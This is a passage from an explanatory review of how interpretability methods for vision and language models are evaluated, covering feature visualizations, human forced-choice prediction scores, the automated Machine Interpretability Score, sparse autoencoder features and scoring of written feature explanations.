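In this formula, v is the average agreement between a visualization and photographs of its class, s is the agreement between photographs of the same class, and d is the agreement between photographs of different classes. For a visualization of the class "cat", a score of 1 means the network processes it like another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means it is no closer to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza is.

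The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random classes with ten visualizations each. Two other measures of agreement showed the same pattern.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed because they are unusual images, so the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object still matched each other much better than a visualization matched photographs of its class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result.

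Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports. Their measure counts every unit in a layer equally, including the many that may have little influence on the "cat" unit, so a visualization could activate the few important units correctly and still get a low score. The check also covers only the last layer's units, while Olah's most careful work concerns curve detectors much earlier in the network. But scores are near 0 in the middle layers, where Olah's article finds patterns and parts of objects, and this is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visualization is a purified version of what the photographs have in common.

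Natural examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, so passing is no evidence that people will interpret them correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow in a meadow would pass the check, but viewers would wrongly think the unit detects cows.

### Two units with the same visualization

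The paper's mathematical argument starts from the fact that a feature visualization shows only where a function reaches its maximum. Researchers sometimes add an image for the minimum, but neither image determines what the function does elsewhere.

In a toy example, an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ (left) and x₂ (right) ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit computes f = x₁, so it responds to a bright left pixel. Another computes g = 1 − x₂, so it responds to a dark right pixel.

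| Image | f = x₁ | g = 1 − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left bright, right dark | 1 | 1 |
| Left dark, right bright | 0 | 0 |
| Both bright | 1 | 0 |
| Both dark | 0 | 1 |

Both units reach their maximum on the image in the first row and their minimum on the image in the second. Someone who sees only those two images cannot know whether the left or the right pixel matters, and the units have opposite outputs for the other two images. Each unit also reaches its maximum on a second image, which might reveal which pixel matters. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂) avoid this problem because they share a single maximum and a single minimum, and for two bright pixels they give 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

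The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a person knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. If they guess halfway between the two values for every other image, they can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualizations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The visualizations don't even guarantee that people can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function from image to activation is a neural network doesn't help. Better guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is a straight line with a single input.

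The theorem is compatible with the results of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants did much better than chance. It concerns what the images can guarantee for every possible unit, while the experiments tested people only on units from one trained network. People assume that a unit responds to things that look like its visualization. That may be true of most units that training produces, though nobody has proved it.

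The experiments also used query images from the two extremes of a unit's range, where different interpretations tend to agree. In the two-pixel example, suppose one query image has brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and the other has 0.1 and 0.7. The first activates both f and g more strongly, so a participant would get this trial right without knowing which pixel matters.

The theorem is a weak objection to feature visualization in particular, because it also applies to natural examples and to almost any explanation that consists of a few images. It is a stronger objection to the idea that such images are enough by themselves, an idea that Olah and his co-authors had also rejected. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other methods.

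Their theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. They tested this on 84 units for which Zimmermann's group already had human scores. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimization (a correlation of −0.36 between the change in angle and the score). But a second measure of simplicity showed no relationship with the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

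### Where the critics part from Zimmermann

These critics agree with Zimmermann that attractive pictures are weak evidence that a method works. They disagree about whether a test needs participants, and Zimmermann has worked on tests with and without them. A randomization test can show that a method ignores the network, which user satisfaction would not reveal. Showing that people draw the right conclusion from a picture requires an experiment with people. It makes sense to run the cheaper randomization test first and recruit participants only for the methods that pass.

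A deeper disagreement is over whether to explain finished networks at all. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes reviews of the field for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that people can follow. Geirhos and colleagues come closer to the second approach by suggesting that networks be built with a structure that makes visualizations reliable. But designers can also be wrong about what people will follow. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested ProtoTree, a model that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the image with stored examples. The similarity it assigned to these parts had almost no correlation with participants' judgements (0.06).

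Been Kim's recent work differs most from Zimmermann's tasks because it tests whether people can learn something useful from a network. Kim and her co-authors studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they argue that interpretability researchers have mostly tried to force what machines represent into concepts people already have, "with limited success". They searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, then kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that helped another AI system learn.

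Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. In the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another.

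The procedure resembles Zimmermann's test with natural examples in that people see examples of what a network does and then predict what it will do in new cases. But these participants were among the best players in the world, had time to think, and were learning a skill they cared about. If explanations sometimes have to teach people new concepts, a low score from strangers who answer quickly is weak evidence of what an expert could eventually learn. Zimmermann's demand for a baseline applies here too, though. The study had no comparison group, and grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions might have improved just as much.

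## What a human prediction score measures

In Zimmermann's experiments, a unit's interpretability score is the share of that unit's forced-choice trials that people get right. Later experiments, some of them Zimmermann's own, suggest that a score of 80% often means something narrower than fairly good understanding of the unit.

### Extreme images and ordinary ones

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether people find units easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. They had some reason to expect this, because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger network has less need to use one unit for several features.

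Zimmermann and his colleagues compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some shared a design but were trained on different data, either about a million ImageNet photographs or 400 million images. The researchers drew 767 units at random and recruited more than 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker did 40 real trials and five catch trials, and about 30 people judged each unit. The analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check. All 133,310 responses are public as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability.

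People shown natural examples were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. People did worse with feature visualizations on all seven networks for which the researchers made them. Neither a network's size nor its training data helped, and no newer network beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

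A unit's score with photographs poorly predicted its score with feature visualizations (the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.46, depending on the network). The score therefore depends on the explanation as well as the unit. People were also bad at judging when feature visualizations had helped them. With photographs, their confident answers were more often right than their less confident ones for almost every network, but with feature visualizations this held for at most two networks.

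All these results come from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the researchers ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. They took the strong reference images from the top 180 and the strong query images from the next 20, and they chose the weak images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. The test therefore covered about 0.02% of the photographs at each extreme.

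They then made the task harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger dataset. The reference images still came from the extremes, but the query images now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, although about 12,800 photographs activate it more. With photographs as references, scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower percentiles. With feature visualizations as references, using slightly less extreme queries brought people close to chance. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give exact values. Units that were easy with the most extreme queries did not reliably stay easy with less extreme ones.

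People can tell the few hundred photographs that activate a unit most strongly from the few hundred that activate it least, but much of that ability disappears on less extreme images. This is the best evidence that a score of 80% does not show a general understanding of the unit.

The harder test could be unfair if images at the 95th percentile activate a unit for a different reason than the top images do. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth hump for each. This is only mildly reassuring, because GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the harder test, and a unit that responds to both cats and cars would also show a single hump if both kinds of photograph activate it to similar degrees. But if units do have meanings that appear only below the extremes, anyone who relies on the top nine photographs will miss them too. The test would be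 a fairer measure of what people can learn from photographs if the references also included some that activate the unit only moderately.

### A score without participants

The nine-network study cost about $12,000, and testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images. Their Machine Interpretability Score works as follows:

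1. Take an ordinary trial. Call the query image that really activates the unit more q₊ and the other one q₋.
2. Use DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look, to compare each query image with each reference.
3. For each query image, subtract its average similarity to the weak references from its average similarity to the strong ones. Call the results Δ₊ and Δ₋.
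4. Convert the gap between Δ₊ and Δ₋ into a probability of choosing correctly.
5. Average this probability over 20 trials.

The conversion in step 4 is:

p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when there is no gap. Suppose DreamSim produces these averages:

| Query image | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
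|---|---|---|---|
| q₊ | 0.50 | 0.25 | Δ₊ = 0.25 |
| q₋ | 0.30 | 0.35 | Δ₋ = −0.05 |

Dividing the gap of 0.30 by 0.16 gives about 1.9, so p is about 0.87. The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, almost certainly by mistake. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.66, and the paper reports averages of 0.99. The constant 0.16 is the only part of the formula that the researchers fitted to human data, and they used 5% of the units.

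Across units, the correlation between the machine's scores and the human scores was 0.80. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, so it includes some luck. The researchers estimated that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82.

The correlation across networks was 0.98, measured over 14 conditions because two of the nine networks appear in several versions of the task. The difference between easy and hard versions probably accounts for much of that correlation. LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reached 0.98 across networks, but only about 0.5 across units.

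The researchers also made predictions before collecting answers. They picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, leaving out units that people had already judged. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. They then ran the usual experiment with 236 people, who did best on the units with high machine scores, worst on those with low ones, and in between on random units. The correlation between machine scores and people's performance across these new units was 0.85.

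DreamSim's success gives a reason to doubt that the human score measures understanding. DreamSim only measures how similar pictures look and uses no hypothesis about what a unit detects. If it predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows, people may also be matching pictures, as the critics of the first experiment suspected. This isn't proof, because a unit that detects one clear thing will tend to have similar-looking photographs. That similarity would help both someone who understands the unit and someone who only compares pictures, so the score can't be used to distinguish between them.

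Because they had no participants to pay, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study had found no such link for natural examples, but it compared only nine networks. Much of the variation came from a minority of units that scored barely above chance.

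The researchers also followed a ResNet-50 through its training. Its average score was above chance before training, when its weights were random. Judging by the images, its units seem to have responded mostly to colour at that stage. After one pass through the training data, the score jumped to about 0.93, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

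When an untrained network scores above chance, the explanation may well be correct, since a random unit can respond to blue pictures and a person who sees nine blue pictures can predict that. This differs from the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found in some saliency maps, which seemed to explain learned behaviour that the network no longer had. But the result does mean that a high score can't be read as a sign that a unit does anything useful. If engineers trained networks to raise the score, they might get a lot of colour detectors. Zimmermann and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that people might build networks that do very well on the metric while their decisions remain obscure, and then trust them too much.

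Other researchers have automated related judgements. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces measures of how clearly a feature's examples share a theme and whether they have several themes. It compares these measures with people's perceptions in user studies.

### Single units and sparse autoencoders

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their nine-network study assumes each feature corresponds to a single unit. They defend this assumption by noting that people do better than chance, but accept that this doesn't rule out other ways a network could represent features. If a network spreads its features over many units, a low score might mean only that the researchers tested individual units instead of the features.

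Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features that are spread out in this way. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so each position in the list tends to represent a recurring pattern of activations, which researchers treat as a feature.

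The Machine Interpretability Score also works for sparse autoencoder features, and an appendix to the 2024 paper gives exploratory results. On one GoogLeNet layer, where the original units already averaged 0.912, sparse autoencoders brought no clear gain, and two competing designs scored about the same. On a ResNet-50 layer where the units averaged 0.854, sparse autoencoders reached up to 0.922. Two layers are too few to generalize from, but the results suggest that the benefit depends on how hard the original units were to interpret.

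Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object both to testing single units and to the forced-choice task. They argue that people can answer the task by elimination. If the weak references show corn, a participant can reject the query image that contains corn and still not know what the unit detects.

To check this, they kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal very little. People still got 60.0% right on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another). Both results were significantly above 50%.

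In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 only 23, which reverses the ranking. But the reversal depends on how one adjusts for the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 58% of the 40 points available above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 gained 58% of about 46, so by that calculation the two are level. It is safer to conclude that a three-point difference between networks means nothing.

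Elimination reflects some knowledge of a unit, because someone who knows that the unit ignores corn knows something true about it. But people usually mean much more than this by understanding a unit, and a raw score doesn't distinguish such partial knowledge from fuller understanding.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks without a wrong image to eliminate. In both, participants see a feature visualization, nine natural examples and heatmaps that mark where the feature is active in each example. In the first task, they click on a new image where they expect the feature to be. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words.

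A second heatmap, for the new image, determines the score for a click. A click scores 50% on a spot of average activation and 100% on the most active spot. If the average activation lies at the 70th percentile of the image's pixels and the participant clicks on a pixel at the 85th, the click scores 75%, because the 85th percentile is halfway between the 70th and the 100th. One program measures how well the written descriptions fit the feature's images (plausibility), and another measures how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

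The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final layers of six vision transformers. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections of images. The researchers chose about 6,000 features that mattered for the network's classification of 559 test images. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

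| Network | Training | Location score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
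| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. The networks ranked similarly on the two tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks measure something in common. A feature's location score correlated most strongly (0.91) with how concentrated its activity was in one part of the image.

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a shorter report on the clicking task, found that networks also scored higher if they grouped things into broad categories as people do (0.84). Agreement with people about finer visual similarities made no detectable difference.

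Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' claim that interpretability is unrelated to accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and location score was −0.48, almost the same as in the survey of 835 networks, but it was not statistically significant because the sample was so small.

Chance is a weak baseline for the clicking task. It means clicking on a spot of average activation, but someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object would probably do better, since the features were important for classifying the image. Testing a group that saw only the new image would show how much of the 71% to 86% score came from the explanation.

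Sparse autoencoders add another uncertainty because some of their features may be products of one particular training run, whereas units are part of the network itself. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set. Restricting the analysis to the stable features changed the location scores by at most about three points, so the comparison between networks is reasonably robust.

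Asking people whether an explanation is clear can be misleading. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relies on clarity ratings, with four people and two AI models rating from 1 to 4 how clear a common concept was in synthetic images of 100 sparse-autoencoder features. These ratings can show which method produces the clearest-looking images, but not whether viewers are right about the feature.

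### Written explanations for language models

When researchers test explanations of a language model's features, the explanation is usually a sentence and the participant is usually another language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two main systems. In OpenAI's 2023 system, GPT-4 reads the explanation and simulates the feature's activations, which researchers compare with the real ones. In Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, a model has the simpler task of judging whether the feature is active in a given passage, which costs about 150 times less. Like Zimmermann's task, both are versions of forward simulation.

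*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a version in which the judge rates every token (a word or part of a word) from 0, "nothing to do with the description", to 9, the strongest possible instance. The explanation's score is the correlation between these ratings and the real activations. The paper focuses mainly on structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which are patterns in a test's construction that can reveal the answers without the explanation. For example, if the most active word always came in the middle of the passage, a judge that always chose the middle would do well with any explanation, including a false one.

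A remedy is to run the same test without the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, defines an explanation's utility as:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, feature visualizations had a utility of seven percentage points in the experiment with covered photographs (67% minus 60%). A shortcut in the data would raise both percentages, so its effect would largely cancel out. The survey proposes the same subtraction for how often people fix a model's errors, which is closer to the test that Adebayo and colleagues set.

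This applies the core of Zimmermann's method to language models, but it is less strict than he asks for. A sentence about a feature could have a positive utility and still help less than the ten passages that activate the feature most, which are the textual equivalent of natural examples and take no effort to write. The choice of judge also matters, since a language model may make good use of a sentence that people would misread. Researchers therefore still need to check automated measures of this kind against people. A good way to do this is to follow the test with 236 people, computing the scores first and then seeing whether people succeed and fail where the scores predict.
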